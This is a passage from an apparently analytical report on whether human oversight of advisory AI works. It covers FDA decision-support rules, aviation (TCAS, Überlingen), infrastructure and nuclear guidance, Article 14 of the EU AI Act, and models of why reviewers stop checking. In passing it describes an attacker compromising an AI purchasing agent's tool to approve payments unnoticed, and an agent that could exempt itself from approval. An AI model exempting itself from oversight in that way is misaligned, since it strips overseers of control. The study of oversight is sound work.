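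The exemption is hardest to apply to software that uses a language model. FDA hardly mentions AI in the guidance, although Makary presented the revision as a step forward for AI. At the March briefing, an official said only that such software "may meet" the independent-review criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations.

A fluent explanation is not enough to do that. Suppose the patient has had joint pain and a rash for several months, and the model diagnoses lupus, an autoimmune disease, citing these symptoms and a positive antibody test. The doctor confirms all three facts in the record. But the patient also takes hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug that can cause a similar illness, and the explanation doesn't mention it. Checking the explanation would not expose the error, because every statement in it is true. The doctor would have to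 review the medication list independently to find it.

The model could come closer to passing if it linked each step to a passage in a named guideline, listed the parts of the record it had used and pointed out what was missing. The doctor could then notice that it had not used the medication list. The explanation might still not show what influenced the diagnosis, because the model generates both. One example in FDA's guidance, a program that recommends follow-up after a mammogram report, fails partly because doctors cannot tell which variables mattered most.

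The status of such a model also depends on the question. If the record leaves only one plausible diagnosis, FDA might not object to the model giving only that one. If three are plausible and the model still gives only one, it is a device. Hardian Health raises this problem for OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering product. Users can ask it almost anything, including to diagnose a particular patient, and Hardian considers it unclear whether the product is a device, exempt decision support or neither. The emphasis on intent makes its status harder to settle, because a maker may describe its product as a reference tool while doctors use it to make diagnoses.

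On 18 August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the approach in FDA's discussion paper would assess risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The discussion paper concerns devices, and the Chamber urged FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. Any resulting rules would therefore not cover a language model that qualified for the exemption.

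### Objections to the exemption

The lupus example shows why an explanation does not ensure that a clinician will catch an error. An explanation can help a clinician find a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive, and trials would have to determine which effect is larger. FDA's guidance specifies what clinicians should receive but does not require evidence that it helps them catch more errors.

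Busy clinicians may also skip the review. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients in a day, the software makes two recommendations for each, and checking one properly takes three minutes. Checking them all would take two hours a day. The software could still qualify if none of the decisions is urgent, because FDA considers how quickly a clinician must make a decision but not how many the clinician has to make.

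The exemption also doesn't require anyone to measure how much doctors rely on the software after its release. FDA can monitor devices on the market, but exempt software is not legally a device. A maker could follow every recommendation in the guidance and never learn whether doctors open the explanations. A hospital could measure reliance by logging how often they do and by occasionally planting a wrong recommendation.

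Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety to some extent. They worry most about risk scores and likely diagnoses from software that nobody has properly validated. This gap is serious because independent review works worst for that kind of software. A doctor can check a recommendation against a guideline, but cannot tell from one patient whether a 12% risk should have been 20%.

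Some critics think FDA still asks for too much. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, another law firm's analysis, argued that the 2022 version added its own conditions to Congress's recommendation criterion. That argument was strong against excluding urgent software under that criterion, an exclusion FDA has since dropped. It is weaker against excluding such software under the independent review criterion, because clinicians can't review a recommendation if they don't have time.

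### Replies

Defenders of a light approach argue that regulation costs money and delays useful tools. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers, warns that poorly designed rules could discourage investment and keep beneficial products from patients. Its general argument doesn't estimate either effect, and it is about devices rather than exempt software. Still, the argument is persuasive for drug-interaction warnings, reminders about overdue tests and tools that match patients to guidelines, because these are easy to check and requiring FDA review for each one might leave doctors with fewer of them. It is much less persuasive for a program whose recommendations the doctor cannot compare with anything.

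FDA clearance would not necessarily solve the problem of reliance either, because doctors might check a program less once the agency had established that it was accurate, though they would at least be relying on a tested program.

Another reply is that clinicians are already accountable for their decisions. A doctor who follows bad advice may be sued or lose their licence, so has good reason to review the advice. But liability usually applies after a patient is harmed, and only if someone traces the harm to the decision. Fear of blame can also discourage doctors from rejecting advice, as the EDPS suggested.

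The medical profession does not seem confident in this arrangement. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in shifting liability away from their members. But if they are right, their argument applies even more strongly to exempt software, where the clinician's review is supposed to substitute for FDA's.

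Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a specific framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Under his proposal, these systems would be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

Without a new law, FDA could make a smaller reform by asking makers to test clinicians with planted wrong recommendations at a normal working pace. FDA already says that makers may need usability testing to show that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, but at the March briefing it had no specific test to suggest. If the clinicians accepted most of the wrong recommendations, the maker would find it hard to argue that its software enables independent review.

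## Written rules: aircraft, power grids and nuclear plants

The FDA divides software into two groups, exempt software that a clinician can check and software it regulates as a device. Europe's aviation regulator instead grades AI systems by how much of the decision-making and action they take over, and it expects some to go beyond giving advice.

### EASA's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, issued in March 2024, sets out three levels of AI application and splits each in two. The examples below use hypothetical software that helps an air traffic controller keep aircraft apart.

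| Level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | The person does both | Marks two flights that may come too close |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | The person does both, with help in choosing | Suggests turning one of the flights left |
| 2A: cooperation | The system can do both for tasks the person assigns, under oversight | Sends routine instructions while the controller watches |
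| 2B: collaboration | Person and system share the work and can redivide it as they go | Works out a plan for busy airspace with the controller |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | The system does both, and a person monitors remotely | Separates traffic while someone stands by |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | The system does both | Separates traffic with nobody watching |

An advisory-only rule would stop at Level 1, where the person carries out every action. At Level 2 the system can act, but the person can override it at any time. EASA considers the person's accountability unchanged at both levels and expects to rethink it only for Level 3. This seems optimistic for Level 2, because a controller who supervises automatic instructions has to notice a mistake after the software has sent it, while one who only receives suggestions can stop a mistake by not passing it on.

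The levels describe how a system works, not how people use it, so a Level 1B system stays Level 1B even if the controller accepts every suggestion it makes.

EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal would apply them to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a draft of its next guidance, which adds Level 3 and covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Consultation on the draft closed on 12 August.

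In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggested that regulators ask whether the role they expect a person to play is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. It also proposed that AI tools used by approved aviation organisations might not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. This resembles the FDA exemption but is stricter in one respect, because it requires somebody to check the output, while the FDA requires that a clinician be able to check it.

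### How TCAS gives an order

Aviation moved one system from advice towards control long before these levels existed. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots of nearby aircraft and gives them instructions for avoiding a collision. It uses fixed rules rather than rules learned from data, and EASA's AI guidance is not aimed at certified systems of that kind. But pilots, like other people who receive advice from a machine, must decide whether to follow it when another source disagrees.

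The US Congress required TCAS on large airliners after two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. The version that airliners use, TCAS II, works as follows:

1. About once a second, it sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft. From their replies it works out how far away they are, how high they are flying and how soon they will be closest.
2. Roughly 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point, depending on altitude, it issues a "traffic advisory", which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare to act.
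3. If the danger persists, it issues a "resolution advisory" about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. This is a spoken instruction such as "climb, climb", and a cockpit display shows how fast to climb or descend.
4. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate by radio, so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend.
5. The pilots should respond within about five seconds. When the danger has passed, TCAS announces "clear of conflict" and they return to their assigned altitude.

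TCAS coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft, so it is dangerous for only one crew to comply. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are 25 seconds from colliding, and both crews take five seconds to react. If one aircraft then climbs and the other descends, each at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), each moves about 500 feet in the remaining 20 seconds and they pass about 1,000 feet apart. If one crew follows TCAS and the other climbs or descends in the same direction on someone else's instructions, the aircraft may still collide.

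### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Germany's accident investigation bureau reconstructed the events in a 2004 report.

A controller in Zurich was handling two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone system and a visual warning of conflicts. The controller noticed the danger late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

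The Boeing's crew descended. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS had issued a command to climb, but the controller repeated the instruction to descend, more urgently, and the crew continued down. The controller did not know that TCAS had issued commands to either crew. The aircraft collided at just under 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board, many of them schoolchildren.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller. Either source of instructions alone would probably have kept them apart. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved in opposite directions. Without TCAS, the Boeing would presumably have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

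The investigators listed the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre contrary to TCAS as immediate causes. They also blamed the night staffing in Zurich and the rules on TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual described the controller's instructions as one of the most important safeguards against a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, so the crew had reason to think they should obey the controller.

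Two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided in January 2001, after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend instead of a TCAS advisory to climb. Both aircraft descended, and the violent manoeuvre that avoided a collision injured about 100 people.

### From advice to obligation to automatic flight

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets worldwide aviation standards, clarified its procedures. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

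Engineers also changed the software. At Überlingen, TCAS kept instructing the Boeing to descend even though the Tupolev was also descending. A later version, which the EU required on airliners by December 2015, is better at detecting when the other aircraft is not complying and reversing its own instruction in response.

Airbus then introduced a function that lets the autopilot fly a resolution advisory. The A380 gained approval for it in 2009, and Airbus later offered it on other models. Pilots monitor the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot. Airbus argued that startled pilots may respond late, too violently or in the wrong direction, and that an automatic manoeuvre would be gentler and more reliable.

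Both steps had good safety reasons behind them. Pilots have seconds to respond and often cannot see the other aircraft, especially at night or in cloud. A controller's radar picture refreshes only every few seconds, and the controller may not know what instructions TCAS has given the crews. TCAS can also coordinate both aircraft faster than two pilots and a controller can over the radio. Engineers can test its logic on huge numbers of simulated encounters and compare the results with recorded flights. A wrong instruction usually takes an aircraft a few hundred feet off its altitude, which the crew can correct.

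Strict obedience also has drawbacks. TCAS depends on the altitude that the other aircraft's transponder reports, so a faulty report can produce a bad instruction. It also doesn't account for everything else the controller is managing, and a sudden climb may bring an aircraft closer to a third one. The rule partly addresses this by letting pilots refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft, and ground and stall warnings take priority over TCAS. But pilots can seldom tell within five seconds that a transponder is wrong. ICAO in effect accepted that pilots would sometimes obey a bad instruction, because letting each crew choose would be more dangerous.

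TCAS still issues "advisories", although pilots have little choice about following them. The manual version looks like Level 1 on EASA's scale because a person flies the manoeuvre, and the automatic version looks more like Level 2, but TCAS usually determines the manoeuvre in both. The rule is therefore supposed to produce a high rate of agreement between pilots and TCAS, and a low rate would be a safety problem.

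Regulators changed the rule openly after an investigation, kept a narrow exception and told controllers when to stop giving instructions, so this was not automation creep. The case for the change also depends on conditions that may not hold elsewhere. Nuclear attack warning has no comparable record of real encounters to learn from, and a leader cannot undo a launch.

### Guidance for industrial control systems

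Power stations, waterworks and factories use operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on adding AI to these systems. The guidance states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because such AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible answers.

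The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless there is a human in the loop, but they do not require that AI only advise. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. If AI changes a plant's control logic, they suggest adding points where a person must step in, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold.

The agencies also recommend network designs that can make an advisory limit hard to break. The plant sends data out to the AI system, which has no standing connection back in. A program that predicts generator failures could then read temperatures and vibrations and recommend a repair, but an intruder who took it over could not use it to stop the generator. This design does not protect against bad advice, so the agencies also want staff to check the output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or what they can see and hear.

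In CISA's fictional example, the program predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. That gives an engineer time to inspect the machine and ask for a second opinion, which makes this an easy case for an advisory-only rule. An alarm in a control room may leave an operator only minutes. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. It advises plants to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur.

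Operators can refuse the system's advice, or carry on if it fails, only if they can run the plant without it. CISA recommends a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, and warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode the skills this requires. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd (2026) in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. An industry coalition that campaigns for more spending on security relayed the result, which concerns manual operation in general rather than the loss of an AI system. Even so, it suggests that many operators could not do without their automated systems for long.

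In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of Australia (ASD's ACSC), the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published advice on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and requiring human approval before any high-impact action. People should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made that decision could exempt itself.

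The same advice supports giving agents more independence in stages and evaluating them continuously to decide whether to extend or withdraw it. This is the opposite of automation creep, provided that somebody makes each decision and is willing to withdraw independence. In one of the guidance's examples, an organisation instead gives a purchasing agent broad access and reviews its permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust its output, and an attacker who compromises one of its tools can approve payments without setting off an alarm.

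All of this is voluntary, and CISA's document provides for no inspections. The US standards institute NIST is also working on guidance for this sector, which *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined in April.

### Nuclear plants and power grids

Nuclear plants already let machines act without human approval. If a critical measurement passes a set limit, the protection system automatically shuts down the reactor, because waiting for an operator could be dangerous and an unnecessary shutdown usually costs only money. This works because engineers know in advance which action is safe. In a nuclear weapons crisis, the safe response to a doubtful warning is usually to do nothing, so the argument for automatic action does not apply.

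US rules let only licensed operators work a reactor's controls, but this does not necessarily limit AI to advice, since plants also have automatic controls that operators supervise. A data scientist at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said a review had found its regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt" to AI, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). The same review led the NRC to consider more specific requirements. Fierce Network's opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* argues that the NRC contradicts itself by considering its existing rules sufficient while acknowledging that it has none specifically for AI in plants.

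The two positions are compatible if AI only advises, because the existing rules on operators and safety equipment still apply, but they are harder to reconcile if AI runs the plant. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International lists gaps in the regulatory guides, which assume, for example, that a control room must be fit for people to work in. A plant without operators would mainly need to protect its equipment.

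Regulators abroad are also still working out the details. In September 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published shared principles for AI in nuclear applications, and the NRC is now working with France and Germany on how to apply such principles. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international exercise in which participants worked through a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time.

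Grid operators also combine automatic action with human command. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve. People in control rooms make slower decisions, such as telling a power station to change its output. North America's reliability standards define an "operating instruction" as "a command by operating personnel" and exclude discussion of options. Under this definition, software can propose that a power station reduce its output, but the proposal becomes an operating instruction only when a person issues it.

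The standards also require control-room operators to hold a certificate of competence. This requirement establishes who is in charge, but not whether that person has examined the software's proposal.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses this problem by requiring makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk category includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. A system that monitors water pressure to prevent accidents is one example.

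The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs of malfunction;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly if the system gives recommendations for people to act on;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these duties address detection and the power to refuse more directly than the nuclear texts or the FDA exemption do. They are weaker on time, which Article 14 does not mention, and they do not explicitly protect an employee whose employer punishes overrides. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, because an operator could take a course on it and still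 accept every wrong recommendation.

Article 14 allows a system to act by itself if people can oversee it, so it isn't an advisory-only rule. It may not apply to some advisory systems at all, because the Act exempts certain systems in sensitive fields if they do not pose a significant risk, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers systems that do only limited work, such as a preparatory task. The maker assesses whether its system qualifies, which depends on how much influence the advice will have, and that can be hard to know before people start using the system.

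These duties were due to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, but EASA's proposed specifications are meant to bring the Act's requirements into aviation law.

### The four fields compared

In the table, the medicine column covers software under the FDA exemption, and the aviation column covers TCAS, which has the most settled rule. Of the four cases, only TCAS has a rule that normally requires following the advice.

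| | Nuclear weapons | Medicine | Aviation | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is reserved to a person | The decision to use the weapons, and in some texts the steps that inform it | The decision about the patient | Flying the manoeuvre, unless the autopilot does, and refusing it if it would endanger the aircraft | Safety decisions and high-impact actions, under voluntary guidance |
| Time to decide | Minutes after an attack warning, months for peacetime planning | Enough to review the basis, since urgent decisions fall outside the exemption | About five seconds | From minutes for an alarm to weeks for maintenance |
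| Must the person be able to check the basis? | No | Yes | No | Recommended now; in the EU, overseers of high-risk systems must be able to interpret the output from December 2027 |
| Who verifies compliance | No outside body | The maker first; the FDA can examine the design and labelling | Airlines and aviation authorities, who can use recorded flight data | Mostly the operators themselves; EU authorities will enforce Article 14 |
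| What happens if the person refuses | The texts set no penalty, but ignoring a true warning could be disastrous | The exemption sets no penalty, though an employer might | It breaches the procedure unless the safety exception applies, and may cause a collision | Staff use other evidence, conventional automation or manual control, if they still can |

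## Theory: why people stop checking advice

Most of these rules depend on someone checking the advice before acting on it. Economists, psychologists and engineers have proposed several explanations for why people might stop checking, and each leads to testable predictions.

### The cost of checking

A check pays off only if the advice is wrong and the check exposes the error. A reviewer who weighs the cost against that prospect will check when:

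*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is how much checking raises the chance of catching the error, *L* is the reviewer's own loss if the error gets through, and *c* is the cost of the check. Rearranging shows that the reviewer stops checking when *p* falls below *c* / (*d* × *L*).

Suppose a benefits officer reviews software that recommends whether to pay claims. A check takes three minutes and catches 60% of errors, all of which the officer would otherwise miss. The officer later spends 100 minutes reworking and explaining each missed error. Once the error rate falls below 3 / (0.6 × 100), or 5%, checking takes more time than it saves, and the officer will stop.

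Claimants may lose far more from a mistake than the officer does. If the total harm is equivalent to 10,000 minutes, checking is worthwhile for society whenever the error rate is above 0.05%. When the rate is between 0.05% and 5%, the officer has no personal reason to make checks that would benefit society. The two limits differ by a factor of 100 because the total harm is 100 times the officer's own loss.

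Better software can therefore make the results worse. When the software's error rate is 6%, the officer checks its advice, and 2.4% of claims are decided wrongly. If an update cuts the error rate to 4%, the officer stops checking, and 4% of claims are decided wrongly. Claimants are better off than before the update only once the software's error rate drops below 2.4%.

Reviewers also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to fix it, while a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking stops saving time at an error rate of about 0.85%. Above that rate, workers who know how accurate the software is will let errors through in 0.85% of tasks, whether the software errs in 2% of them or 20%, because they respond to greater accuracy by checking for less time, which makes the work faster.

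Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers. When Lijo told the reviewer that a drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. But Lijo stated the costs in the reviewer's prompt, and people may not weigh them as precisely.

People seem to weigh the effort of checking advice against the reward for being right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Participants followed wrong advice less often when its explanation was easier to check or when a correct answer earned more money. The experiments establish the direction of the effect but provide little evidence of its size in a hospital or control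 room.

An employer could raise *L* by paying reviewers for accuracy, but this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports that firms may even prefer less reliable AI as a result, because it keeps people engaged. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if pay is linear in accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies that minimum by ten. Yin, Su and Li propose planting errors and paying a bonus for each one caught, so that the reward for checking depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the AI makes.

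The cost explanation would be in trouble if reviewers checked no more often when checks became quicker or when missed errors cost them more.

### Workload

A reviewer who wants to check everything may not have time. Suppose an AI system makes 200 recommendations in a 480-minute shift, and 1% of them are wrong. A full check takes 10 minutes and catches 90% of errors, while a skim takes 20 seconds and catches 10%. If the reviewer fully checks *n* recommendations and skims the rest, then:

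10 × *n* + (200 − *n*) / 3 = 480

So about 43 full checks fit into the shift, covering 21% of the recommendations. The reviewer catches 90% of the errors in those and 10% of the errors in the rest, or about 27% overall. At 600 recommendations a shift, skimming takes so much time that only 29 full checks fit, and the share of errors caught falls to about 14%.

This assumes that the reviewer spreads the full checks at random. If all the wrong recommendations looked doubtful and got a full check, the catch rate would be 90%. If they all looked routine and got only a skim, it would be 10%. Reliable information about which cases are doubtful could help much more than a few extra minutes per shift.

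Accuracy may not improve fast enough to offset growth in volume. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications reaching a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, and harmful approvals still rise by half. Errors rise by more in the shift example because the catch rate also falls. About 1.5 errors get through per shift with 200 recommendations and a 1% error rate, compared with about 2.6 with 600 recommendations and a 0.5% error rate.

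*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of the same loss of control among people. A manager has the final say over a subordinate's proposals but has time to investigate only some of them. The manager approves the rest unexamined, because picking an alternative without information would probably be worse. If the manager is well informed about 20% of decisions and the subordinate, independently, about 95%, the subordinate in effect makes 76% of them. Overload and urgency both increase that share. Approving proposals unexamined makes sense in the model only because the two people's interests overlap, so the result applies to software only if its recommendations generally serve the reviewer's aims.

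Heavier workloads do not always produce more deference. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) quotes a 1972 paper by H. W. Sinaiko in which operators let a computer do most of the task assignment when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. They may have been overriding good advice, so this does not show that they caught more errors. A workplace where volume rose sharply and reviewers kept catching the same share of planted errors would be stronger evidence against the workload explanation.

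### Loss of skill and attention

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants, where automatic controls did the routine work and people stood by to take over. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a novice. When operators take over, they also need to know what the plant is doing. Some came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant's behavior, which nobody can do before an emergency. Emergencies also demand more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

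An advisory system leaves the action to a person, so manual skills may survive. Judgment is more at risk, because people who follow advice get little practice working out the answer themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and adds that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the knowledge they need to supervise the AI. Field studies have measured some loss of skill among experienced staff.

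Attention fails much faster than skill. Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Boredom may also lead operators to underuse automation. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

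Rare errors are harder to spot even during an active check. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research in which human inspectors missed a disproportionate share of rare targets. In the checking condition, *d* therefore falls as *p* falls. Better software can still reduce the number of errors that get through. If the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% and the share of errors that reviewers catch drops from 80% to 50%, the number getting through falls from 10 per 1,000 cases to 2.5.

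Reviewers may also struggle with the same cases as the software. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security, shows that more errors then escape than the two separate failure rates would suggest. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is not an independent check either. Ghanem proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on planted errors from other sources. A reviewer who misses 60% of the system's errors and 20% of the planted ones would score three. A test using only planted errors would greatly overstate how well that reviewer catches the system's errors.

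If staff who have used a system for years perform as well without it as colleagues who never had it, they have not lost skill. Planted errors can test the attention explanation, which predicts that reviewers will catch fewer of them late in a shift and when errors are rare. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, a modelling study, gives some reason to doubt that explanation. In the flight simulation it analysed, participants with constantly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently at first but improved over time. Bonuses can help show whether the problem is attention or effort, since they should persuade a reviewer who finds checking tedious but do little for one who can no longer concentrate.

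### Blame

Catching an error helps only if the reviewer then rejects the advice, which can be risky for them. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the system is named in the record alongside the correct recommendation, while one who follows bad advice can point out that the system recommended it. Managers may therefore punish people more visibly for overriding good advice than for following bad advice.

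In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), McLaughlin and Spiess model a decision-maker for whom a mistake is worse if it went against the recommendation. Take a judge who decides whether to jail or release defendants before trial. Suppose that releasing someone who offends is four times as bad as jailing a harmless person. The judge should then release anyone whose risk of offending is at most 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

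Now suppose that the software recommends jail, and that the judge would suffer an extra personal loss of 5 if a person released against its advice went on to offend. The limit falls to 1 / (1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. The judge will jail people whose risk is between 10% and 20%, despite having already taken the recommendation into account and concluded that release would be better, so what the judge learned about them in court doesn't change the decision.

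McLaughlin and Spiess assume that people face an extra penalty for overriding advice, and suggest audits and public backlash as possible sources. But people are sometimes blamed for following advice. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, recounts that Detroit disciplined staff who had followed a mistaken facial-recognition match. An employer could test the blame explanation by not telling managers who overrides advice. If the override rate did not change, fear of blame was probably not what kept people from overriding.

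### Cases the person never sees

Reviewers can check only the cases they see. In the earlier screening example, the system did not flag 860 cases, five of which contained a real problem. If staff see only the flagged cases, even a perfect reviewer will miss those five. Staff may also come to overrate the system, because nothing in their daily work shows them what it missed. They could look through the unflagged cases, but only one in 172 contains a problem, so the effort of checking discourages that too.

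In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate has a similar power because he chooses which projects to describe to the manager. Software can have the same effect without having any interests of its own. For example, an engineer who raises an alert's threshold to cut false alarms also changes which problems people see.

Selection can also improve decisions. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, participants made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy. The best policy automated the cases in which the AI was confident and left the uncertain ones to people. This policy depends on the AI being right when it is confident. An organisation can check this by having people judge a random sample of the hidden cases without seeing the AI's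 verdict. If they find almost no errors, selection is doing little harm.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks these weaknesses make oversight rules harmful as well as ineffective. Green surveyed policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight expected of them. The policies still make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would require them to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works and submit that evidence to public review.

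If Green is right, an advisory-only rule can increase harm by allowing the use of a system that the public would have rejected if it were fully automatic. The argument applies to current policy, since Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government.

Whether the rule helps depends largely on what agencies would have done without it. If they would have bought the same software and let it act alone, even the overloaded reviewer who catches 27% of errors is an improvement. Green's argument would be weaker if agencies with oversight rules rejected or repaired more faulty systems than similar agencies without them.

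### When deferring is the better choice

People may also stop checking because the system is better than they are. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each judge whether 1,000 patients have a dangerous but treatable illness. The doctor is wrong about 50 patients and the system about 20, including five they both get wrong. They disagree about 60 patients, and the system is right about 45 of them. If the doctor's judgment always stands, there are 50 mistakes. If the doctor always defers to the system, there are 20, and having fewer mistakes may save some patients' lives.

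A doctor who could tell which disagreements they were right about would make even fewer mistakes, only five. But overriding the system is better than always deferring to it only if the doctor is right more than half the time when they override it. The crews in the Überlingen collision would have survived if both had obeyed TCAS. Green accepts that algorithms often outperform officials and that overrides often do harm, and Vasconcelos and colleagues note that where an AI is far better than people, removing people entirely would give the best results. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins asks whether an inattentive human might sometimes be the better partner.

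This argument is strong, but it is weaker in situations where an advisory-only rule matters most, such as tampering or conditions unlike any in the test data, because a system's average accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform in them. Records of disagreements between people and the system could settle the question for a particular workplace. If people were right in most of them, habitual deference would be causing deaths there.

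Deference also requires somebody to know how accurate the system is. By Lijo's calculation, an organisation that wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85% has to audit 352 pieces of work and find no errors. It would have to repeat the audit whenever an update or a new kind of case might have changed the error rate. Some people therefore have to keep checking so that the rest can stop.

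## Controlled experiments: how often people follow wrong advice

Researchers running an experiment know which recommendations are wrong, whereas a log of how often people agreed with an AI doesn't show this. They can also randomly assign people to receive good advice, bad advice or none, which lets them measure how many mistakes the advice caused.

### Simulated flight

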